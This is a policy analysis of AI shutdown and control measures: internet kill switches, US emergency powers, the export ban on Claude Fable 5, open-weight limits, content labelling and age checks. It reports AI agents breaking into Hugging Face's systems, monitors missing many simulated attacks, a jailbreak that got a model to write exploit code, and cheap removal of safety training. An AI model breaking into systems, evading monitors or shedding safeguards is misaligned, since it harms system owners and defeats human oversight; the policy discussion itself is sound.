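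Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. A shutdown might help if recovery is possible, because people could clean isolated machines one by one, but otherwise it would at best delay the outcome. Gruetzemacher calls for investment in resilience beforehand, so that an AI would have fewer systems to attack.

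It is harder to argue that a shutdown would come in time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, 2026, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. Companies have since tried to respond faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI staff must now pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

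Monitoring still misses many attacks. Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of them every time and never caught 20 of them. These tests involved a company watching its own systems, which is easier than watching the world's computers.

A company can also act faster than a government, since it knows its own system. But Vermeer told USA Today that a company has little reason to use a switch that would anger customers and expose it to lawsuits, unless it is liable for the damage caused by leaving the switch unused. Officials have less of a conflict of interest, but they would probably depend on the company for information.

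The false-alarm problem depends on how much is at stake. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, s the amount by which a shutdown would lower the chance of catastrophe if the threat is real, L the loss from a catastrophe, and C the cost of the shutdown. A shutdown is worthwhile on average if p × s × L is greater than C. If C is 1% of L and s is 10 percentage points, a shutdown is worthwhile when p is greater than 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 10%.

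Now suppose that a runaway AI appears in 1% of years, and that monitoring always detects it but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other years. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. By this reasoning, officials should shut down the internet at every alarm, although about five alarms in six would be false.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects an enormous catastrophe may have to accept that most shutdowns will be mistaken. The result also depends heavily on s. If an outage hampered human defenders more than the AI, s would be negative, and a shutdown would be wrong even if the threat were certain. Vermeer makes a similar point about electromagnetic pulses.

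A run of outages in November 2026 showed how such confusion could arise. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that they affected Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and CNN at a time when many people already feared rogue AI. The Trump administration insisted that the outages were unconnected. An official with a shutdown switch would have had to judge within hours whether that was true.

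### What real shutdowns show

Governments already shut down the internet often, almost always to control people. *When repression meets resistance*, a report by the digital-rights group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since the group began counting in 2016. The count includes blocks on individual platforms. Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95, followed by India with 65. Conflict set off 125, and at least 70 coincided with grave abuses such as murder or torture. Seventy-five were still in force at the start of 2026, which suggests that cuts can be hard to end.

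The closest parallel to shutting down the internet to stop an AI comes from Russia, where the government said it was cutting mobile internet to stop drones. Early evidence suggests there were hundreds or thousands of disruptions in 2025, across almost every region. Access Now objects that drones can fly without mobile internet and that many of the cuts came in places with no drone attacks. If that is right, the public lost service while many of the drones could still fly. Vermeer fears a similar result with an AI.

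Estimates of the economic cost of shutdowns vary with the method. The Internet Society uses a statistical model of how shutdowns have affected economies. Its tracking page, *Internet Shutdowns*, put the loss for the 12 months to January 2026 at about $83 million and listed 96 total or partial shutdowns since January 2025, or less than $1 million each. In 2016, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used a simpler calculation based on the size of each economy, how much it relied on the internet, and how long the shutdown lasted. He estimated that 81 shutdowns in a year cost $2.4 billion, or about $30 million each.

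Neither estimate is much help in predicting the cost of a global shutdown. The Internet Society's total is roughly $3,500 for each hour of shutdown, while the US economy alone produces more than $3 billion an hour. Costs would probably also rise faster than the area affected, because a region that loses service can still get money, fuel and repair crews from places that are online, and in a global shutdown those places would be offline too.

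There is little evidence that shutdowns reduce violence. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of India, found more violent protest during shutdowns and no clear effect on peaceful protest. He suggests that peaceful protest needs more coordination than violent protest, so people who lose their means of organising turn to violence. *Pulling the Plug*, Anita Gohdes's 2015 study of Syria, found that government forces killed more people during network outages. These studies can't fully separate cause from effect, because governments tend to cut the internet when they expect trouble or plan an attack.

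Those findings show that a government can take most of a region offline when it controls the local providers, though some traffic still gets through. During Tanzania's blackout in October 2025, activists sent out footage in small batches. Governments also cut satellite internet services 14 times in 2025, up from four the year before, as more people used them to stay connected. The findings concern crowds and armies, so they can't show whether a cut would stop software, but a rogue AI could presumably use the same gaps, at least for short messages.

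### US emergency powers over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. In 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor, Congress added a similar power over wired networks, but only for a war or threat of war involving the United States.

Congress wrote this law for radio, telephones and telegraphs, and it is uncertain how far it covers the internet. As written, it would let a president facing a rogue AI use the radio power, which might reach mobile and satellite services, by proclaiming a national emergency. Closing wired networks, which carry most internet traffic, would require a state or threat of war. No court appears to have decided whether an AI with no country behind it could count as a threat of war. The legal case would be easier if the AI came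 from a foreign government, or if officials believed that it did, so the question of blame from the RAND exercise also matters legally.

The government also has a procedure for smaller shutdowns. Standard Operating Procedure 303, adopted in 2006 after the London bombings, sets out how state and federal officials can have mobile service cut off in a tunnel or a whole city, for example when a phone might set off a bomb. Homeland Security staff ask questions to check that the shutdown is necessary and then notify the phone companies. In 2015, a federal appeals court let the department keep most of the text secret.

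Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper proposed a more specific power in 2010. Their bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. Opponents called this an internet kill switch. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president broader authority, and their 2011 version expressly ruled out shutting down the internet. Neither bill passed. In 2020, Senator Rand Paul and colleagues from both parties introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have repealed much of section 706, but it also failed.

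### Proposals since August 2026

The main American proposals of late 2026 would give the government or developers a way to stop AI systems. As reported up to early December, none would add a power to shut down the public internet.

The AI Kill Switch Act, the July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down, was still in committee in late November. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended behaviour that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which is very slow if an AI is copying itself. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.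 The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to have a kill switch but leave them in control of it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September, ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom told an expert panel to study a kill switch for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch.

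In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, the blogger Rosenfeld (2026) proposes mechanical circuit breakers that would automatically cut the internet's power in an AI emergency. This would avoid waiting for an official decision, but the breakers would still need a reliable way to tell a rogue AI from an ordinary fault.

The American bills may do better after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, will then join the House Democratic leadership, though he wants a vote on the act sooner. President Trump remains an obstacle. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

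## Limiting which AI services, models and content people can reach online

Many governments have used narrower controls than an internet shutdown, restricting one chatbot, model, type of content or group of users. People often describe all of these as responses to "AI risk", although the harms differ: catastrophe, crime, loss of privacy, danger to children, and foreign influence, which here includes dependence on a rival country's technology.

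| Control | Case | Main harm addressed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a service | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy | Ended after four weeks |
| | DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Privacy | Apparently still in force |
| | Grok in Southeast Asia, 2026 | Crime and child safety | Ended within about three weeks |
| Holding back a model | Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Foreign military use, hacking | Ended after 18 days |
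| Limiting open-weight models | Hawley's bill, 2025 | Foreign influence | Not law |
| | Plan A, 2026 | Catastrophe | Proposal |
| Removing content | US Take It Down Act | Crime | In force |
| Labelling content | Chinese and EU rules | Deception and fraud | In force |
| Checking age or identity | US GUARD Act | Child safety | Approved in committee |

Only Plan A is mainly about catastrophe, and no government has adopted it.

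### Blocking a chatbot

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It used emergency powers under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's data and hadn't told them it was doing so. It also cited a recent data leak and the lack of any check that users were over 13. OpenAI complied by blocking visitors from Italy. The order didn't require internet providers to do anything.

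The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI published more about how it used personal data, gave Europeans a way to object, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. In December 2024, the Garante fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

The block was easy to get round. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while more Italians started using tools that disguise a user's location.

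In January 2025, Italy acted against DeepSeek's chatbot on the same legal basis as it had against OpenAI. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the service what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. OpenAI had wanted to keep its Italian customers, so it had a reason to negotiate, but DeepSeek's owners replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

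The DeepSeek order covered the company's service, so Italians could still download the open-weight models and run them at home. Running a model at home protects privacy because it sends nothing to China, but an order like this would not address a concern that the models could help someone build a weapon.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 over sexual images. From late December 2025, users of the social network X had used Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and its communications minister called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had sent X and xAI two formal notices and found that their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. After xAI restricted the editing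 of pictures of real people, the Philippines and Malaysia restored access in January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

The ChatGPT and Grok blocks worked by putting pressure on companies that wanted to keep their users, and the companies changed their products within weeks. The blocks were weak barriers to access, and they protected only people in the countries that imposed them. Such national protection makes sense for privacy law but would be of little use against a dangerous model that kept running elsewhere.

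### Holding back a model: Claude Fable 5

The temporary American ban on Claude Fable was legally an export control. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber-defence partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

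Anthropic cut off Americans too, which the letter didn't require, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announces that the company is disabling both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

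Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding. When the company repeated the exploit test, all eight other models it tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the order did very little to reduce the hacking ability available worldwide.

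Commerce relied on two powers. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department can also tell a particular company by letter that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods will reach foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that these "is informed" letters are confidential, so the public learned the terms only when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

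It is doubtful that these powers cover a chatbot. Someone who uses Fable receives answers to questions but never the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review notes that under the department's 2016 rule, merely potential access to a technology does not count as "releasing" it. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside export law. The order was also much broader than its rationale required, since it covered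 Canadians and Germans as well as Chinese and Russian spies.

In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked for the factual basis for the military risk and whether Commerce had followed the consultation steps in the 2018 law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export agency, later told a House committee that no other departments had reviewed the decision and that none were required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. On 23 June, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

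Negotiation ended the ban, apparently before any court had ruled. A second letter from Lutnick, dated 26 June, let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. In it he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

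Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often than before. Ordinary users therefore regained access to a slightly more restricted product.

At about the same time, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though it was not ordered to. Sobhan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the process wasn't "optimal", and that some European lawmakers saw the Anthropic case as evidence of an American "kill switch" over technology Europe relies on.

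Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if Congress sets out a transparent and fair process. Senate negotiators were drafting a similar power in September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their proposal would let the government stop the release of certain advanced models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the three negotiators, described the concern as catastrophic risk from biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators hadn't published a text or settled how strong the power would be. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk, is milder. It includes duties to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

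### Stopping the release or download of open-weight models

The June order could work only because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could switch it off in an evening and later add a better classifier. If the company had released the weights, nobody could have recalled the copies, and users could have removed the safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200. Supporters of limits on open-weight models therefore want governments to act before a model's weights are released.

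Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced Fable's exploit in Anthropic's own tests. Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, and an American order to Anthropic had no effect on K2.7.

The best-known American bill on the subject has a different purpose, which is to separate American AI development from China's. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success had alarmed investors. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, along with exports to China and joint research. The bill doesn't mention downloads, but a court could well treat downloading a Chinese model as importing it. Penalties would follow export law, including its 20-year maximum prison term. Some news coverage turned this into a claim that Americans would go to prison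 for using DeepSeek. The bill went to committee and appears not to have received a vote.

American proposals from 2026 don't go as far. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The report concludes that the models are already widely used in the American economy and the country lacks a competitive alternative. It also warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how securely the models behave. Private individuals could still download them, because the recommended ban covers only federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni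 Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The Trump administration was considering an even lighter measure. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites, to discourage the use of these models without restricting it. The plan would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on an Alibaba model. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

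Plan A would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, wherever the developer was based. Hawley's bill, by contrast, would ban a small, harmless Chinese model and leave a powerful American one alone. A limit meant to prevent catastrophe would have to restrict the powerful model and allow the harmless one.

Opponents of limits reply that open weights help research. Outside scientists can study a model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments on a version that doesn't change, and test safeguards without the developer's permission. This is a strong argument for releasing models of moderate ability, which are enough for most such work. It is weaker for the most capable models, whose developers could give selected researchers access without publishing the weights. In July 2024, when models were much less capable than they are now, the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended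 that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being, because it found too little evidence of the added danger.

Another reply concerns competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that if American companies don't release such models, users will choose Chinese ones, which follow Beijing's content rules and which independent testers have found much easier to jailbreak. The institute, a free-market think tank, proposes protecting leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models would be both good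 enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

Open weights also avoid a single point of control. In June 2026, users worldwide lost access to Fable 5 because of one letter to one company, but no government could do that to a model already on thousands of private disks. This is the main benefit of open weights for people who fear government or corporate power, and the main danger for people who fear catastrophe. The balance depends on how dangerous the next models are likely to be. Most researchers who favour openness think the benefit is larger for today's home models, but a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

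### Removing or labelling AI-made content

Rules on content deal with what people make with AI. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

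The harm is specific and the victims are identifiable, which helps explain why the act passed when most AI bills did not. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) object to the method. The act has few safeguards against false requests, and a platform with a 48-hour deadline may find it safer to delete a lawful picture than to investigate.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Four agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued them under existing laws on cybersecurity and online services. AI services must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data that records who produced the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it or suspect that content is AI-made. A user may ask for a file without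 the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The stated aims include protecting citizens' rights and the public interest. Police could use these records to trace people who use AI for satire as well as fraud.

The EU AI Act contains similar duties in Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Chatbot makers must ensure that users are told they are talking to a machine. Makers of AI generators must add hidden marks to their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, though makers of existing systems have a few extra months to comply. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake of a person, place or event) in the course of their work must disclose it, but a lighter notice is enough for obviously artistic or satirical work. The main purpose is to prevent deception, including impersonation and manipulation of public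 debate.

The Chinese and European rules restrict access less than the other controls do, because they leave the content available. They also depend on cooperation, since a screenshot usually loses the hidden data and someone who runs an open-weight image generator at home can leave the label off. Labels are therefore most useful for identifying material from large commercial services. A foreign propaganda agency or a careful criminal would use a tool that doesn't add them.

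Saxena reports that a draft package of US House bills would override parts of California's watermarking law for three years.

### Age and identity checks for chatbots

The GUARD Act, also by Senator Hawley, is the American bill that would most directly change how people log in to chatbots. The version he introduced in October 2025 covered anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to people in the United States and gave a government-issued ID as one way to prove age. It would ban AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, for anyone under 18. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that all chatbots would have to verify users' ages, so adults would also have to prove their age.

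The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 at the end of April 2026. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, says that parents whose children had died or harmed themselves at a chatbot's direction watched the vote. The committee replaced the original wording, including the passage on identity documents, so press reports on the first version may not describe the current one accurately. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) records the amended bill on 11 May, with 19 co-sponsors from both parties.

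Congress has several related bills. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set child-safety and privacy duties for chatbot companies (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced four more measures on addictive design and chatbots in August (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The House passed its own package in June by 266 votes to 117.

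Laws can also lead to age checks without requiring them. The Kids Online Safety Act, one of the Senate measures, would make platforms take reasonable care to protect minors, but it explicitly imposes no duty to verify age. The Congressional Research Service still expects some companies to check ages to identify minors, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on the bill before the November elections, arguing that companies would restrict lawful speech to avoid liability.

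The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both that bill and the House package on First Amendment grounds, and the EFF has called the GUARD Act a surveillance mandate. Civil-liberties groups also object that some adults have no suitable identity document, that others would stop asking a chatbot about an illness, a pregnancy or an abusive partner if they had to show identification first, and that stored documents can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

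California's Digital Age Assurance Act uses a method that reveals less about users. A phone's operating system or app store tells an app only which of four age groups the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The chatbot company receives no name or document. The age group is based on what someone enters when setting up the device, so a child with a parent's old phone may count as an adult. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that a 2026 amendment addresses fears that the law would cover Linux and other open-source systems. A separate new law requires companies to get independent audits of how safe their companion chatbots are for children.

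This looks much less intrusive for adults than an identity check, but it also looks likely to miss more children. OpenAI already uses another approach, estimating users' ages itself and moving those it thinks are under 18 to a teenage version of ChatGPT. Most people don't have to provide a document, but the company has to analyse their accounts to estimate their ages.

### How the phrase "AI risk" blurs the debate

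These measures can all be called responses to AI risk, but they address different problems, and people on both sides can wrongly cite one as evidence about another. Italy blocked ChatGPT over personal data, so a supporter of Plan A can't use the block to show that Europe had already accepted the argument about catastrophe. Opponents of any limit on dangerous models would make the same mistake if they cited the flaws of identity checks, because the problem with storing passports is irrelevant to whether a government should test a model for its ability to design weapons.

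Public opinion is hard to interpret for the same reason. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters could have been thinking of extinction, their children's use of chatbots, their jobs or their electricity bills, so a politician could claim their support for almost any of the controls above.

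The aims can also conflict. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which reduces one danger but also somewhat reduces privacy. Age checks protect children by collecting more information about everyone. The aims also compete for time in Congress. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

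The debate would be more precise if participants named the harm and then asked whether the control reduces it. An AI service that labels every image, checks every user's age and complies fully with European privacy law could still give a terrorist useful advice about a pathogen, and a service that refuses all such requests could still leak its users' medical questions. Critics who suspect that the stated harm is a pretext are making a separate argument about the motives of the people who want the control.

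## The objection that safety controls serve censorship and surveillance

Opponents of AI restrictions often argue that safety is an excuse and that the result will be censorship or surveillance. They may mean that supporters are hiding their aims, that later governments will misuse the controls, or that the controls will harm speech and privacy even if officials use them honestly. The evidence for a hidden motive behind chip controls is weak, but there is much better evidence that officials have misused other powers. The most serious privacy dispute is about who could see what people ask an AI.

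### Three objections and what each would need

Censorship here means stopping or punishing expression because of its content, whether by a government or by a company under government pressure. Surveillance means systematically collecting information about what people do. A register of AI chip owners is a mild form, and reading what people type into a chatbot is a severe one. A cap on chips isn't censorship in this sense because it applies regardless of what the owner wants to write or generate, though it may leave people with fewer means to do so.

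| Objection | What has to be true | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretext: safety is the stated reason, power over speech the real one | Supporters want that power, and the control would give it to them | Internal documents, private statements, or a design that suits speech control better than safety |
| Function creep: officials later use the control for something else | It creates a list, database or switch with other uses, and law and cost won't stop officials from using it | Similar powers that officials turned on speech, and some idea of how often |
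| Side effects: the control burdens speech or privacy even when used as intended | No narrower design would avoid the burden, and the burden outweighs the gain in safety | Measured burdens, and technical work on narrower designs |

Showing that politicians use AI risk as a pretext wouldn't settle whether the risk is real, since a dishonest politician can exploit a genuine threat. The other two objections remain even if officials are sincere, because a less scrupulous successor could inherit a database they build.

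### The evidence cited for a hidden motive

The fullest official version of the pretext argument comes from Republicans in the US House of Representatives. The House Judiciary Committee's May 2024 press release, *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report*, introduces a staff report on a months-long White House campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon suppress posts, videos and books. The investigators had obtained company emails. In March 2021, a White House adviser asked who he could talk to about "propaganda and misinformation" on Amazon. That July, a Facebook executive told colleagues that pressure from the administration and others had led the company to remove claims that Covid was man-made. The committee found that by the end of the year Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had all changed their content rules in response to White House criticism.

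These documents are evidence of pressure, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote to the committee in August 2024 that the pressure had been wrong. Whether it was illegal remains unsettled, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs in the main lawsuit had no standing to sue.

Two other reports extended the argument to AI. Representative Harriet Hageman, a member of the subcommittee that produced them, summarises both in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The first, in February 2024, accused the National Science Foundation of giving universities and non-profits multi-million-dollar grants to develop AI tools that could censor posts "at scale", and of trying for years to hide its role. A follow-up in December 2024, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. Its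 examples included official pressure on AI companies to advance equity and reduce biased or harmful output. The subcommittee's staff recommended that the government stay out of private decisions about misinformation and bias in AI, and that Congress avoid regulation that would give officials leverage over developers.

That recommendation could apply to a law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, since any licensing power gives the licensing agency leverage. But the evidence behind it concerns what platforms publish and what AI models produce, and doesn't show that anyone proposed limits on chips to control speech. The committee's evidence about AI companies was also incomplete. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, was still asking sixteen technology firms for their communications with the Biden administration.

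President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is probably the best support for treating the two subjects as one campaign. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a measure aimed at severe dangers, and told agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. A reader who distrusted the second provision had some reason to distrust the first. However, a government can sincerely pursue two aims in one order, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

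Both parties have also pressured platforms. At one House Judiciary Committee hearing, Democrats submitted press reports that Twitter kept a database of Republican requests to remove posts, and that the first Trump administration asked Facebook to take down posts about toppling statues. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. These examples undermine the idea that one political side invented AI safety as a cover for censorship, but they make the fear of later misuse more plausible.

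Outside government, the best-known source of this objection is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023 he published an essay on the firm's site that urged readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". The line comes from his response to the second of five fears about AI, that it will damage society through hate speech and misinformation. He argues that the people who pushed social-media companies to remove posts now want the same control over AI, and that this would matter far more because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

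His evidence is his own view of the social-media disputes, which he watched as a director of Facebook. He offers no internal documents, and Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far.

Andreessen treats the fear of extinction separately and dismisses it as a category error. He argues that AI isn't alive and has no goals. He accuses people who hold this fear of wanting prestige or salaries, or of joining something like an apocalyptic cult, but he doesn't claim that they secretly want to censor anyone.

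Andreessen also borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", which comes from Prohibition in the United States. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. He argues that in AI, sincere activists give cover to companies that want regulation to keep out competitors. The pretext he alleges here is financial, and the same suspicion applies to opponents of regulation, since his own firm invests in AI companies. Andreessen concedes that questioning motives isn't enough and that the arguments need to be answered on their merits.

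Some of the confusion comes from the word "alignment". MIRI, which works on extinction risk, used it in the title of a 2014 research agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Andreessen, however, describes "alignment" as a newer term used by people concerned about social harms, and "AI safety" as the term of an earlier group concerned about extinction. Readers who accept his history could mistake an attack on content rules for an attack on research into rogue AI. He merged the subjects more openly in an October 2023 manifesto, which lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a single campaign against technology, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

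The design of the chip proposals is also evidence against a hidden plan to control speech. MIRI's draft lets people keep small clusters at home without inspection and continue running existing open-weight models, including ones whose safeguards they have removed. A censor would have little reason to include these exemptions. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would suit a censor better, but Plan A gives a safety reason for the ban and would also require companies to publish their research.

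A few people who fear catastrophe openly want to restrict speech. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter called for limits on teaching and publishing advanced AI methods. Only researchers with a security clearance would have access, and passing the knowledge on would be a serious crime. The commenter cited the secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as precedents. A Plan A author replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to the idea if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the damage. The pretext argument is wrong about these people because safety is their actual motive. Their restrictions would still be censorship under the definition above, and the objection about side effects applies in full.

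### Powers that officials later turned on speech

Andreessen also makes a function-creep argument in his essay. He accepts that every country bans some content and that material such as child pornography should be off limits. But he argues that once a system for removing terrible material exists, agencies and activists always demand that it cover more, and he calls this slippery slope "an inevitability".

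Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee make a similar claim about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created with support from both parties to protect national security. They allege that the Biden administration turned it into a censorship agency, and they present this as a warning to supporters of a new AI regulator. CISA forwarded reports of false election posts to social-media companies in 2020, when Trump was president. Its defenders reply that the companies made their own decisions. Both sides accept that the agency's work expanded but disagree about whether it amounted to censorship.

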